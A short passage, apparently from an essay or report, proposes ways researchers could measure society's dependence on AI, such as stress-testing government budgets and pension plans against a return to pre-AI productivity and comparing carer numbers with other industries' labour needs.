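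Researchers could look for the wider kind of dependence while AI is still available. They could recalculate government budgets and pension plans assuming productivity returns to its pre-AI level, and count how many governments and plans could still pay what they have promised. In ageing countries, they could also compare the number of carers with the number of workers other industries would need back if AI were lost.
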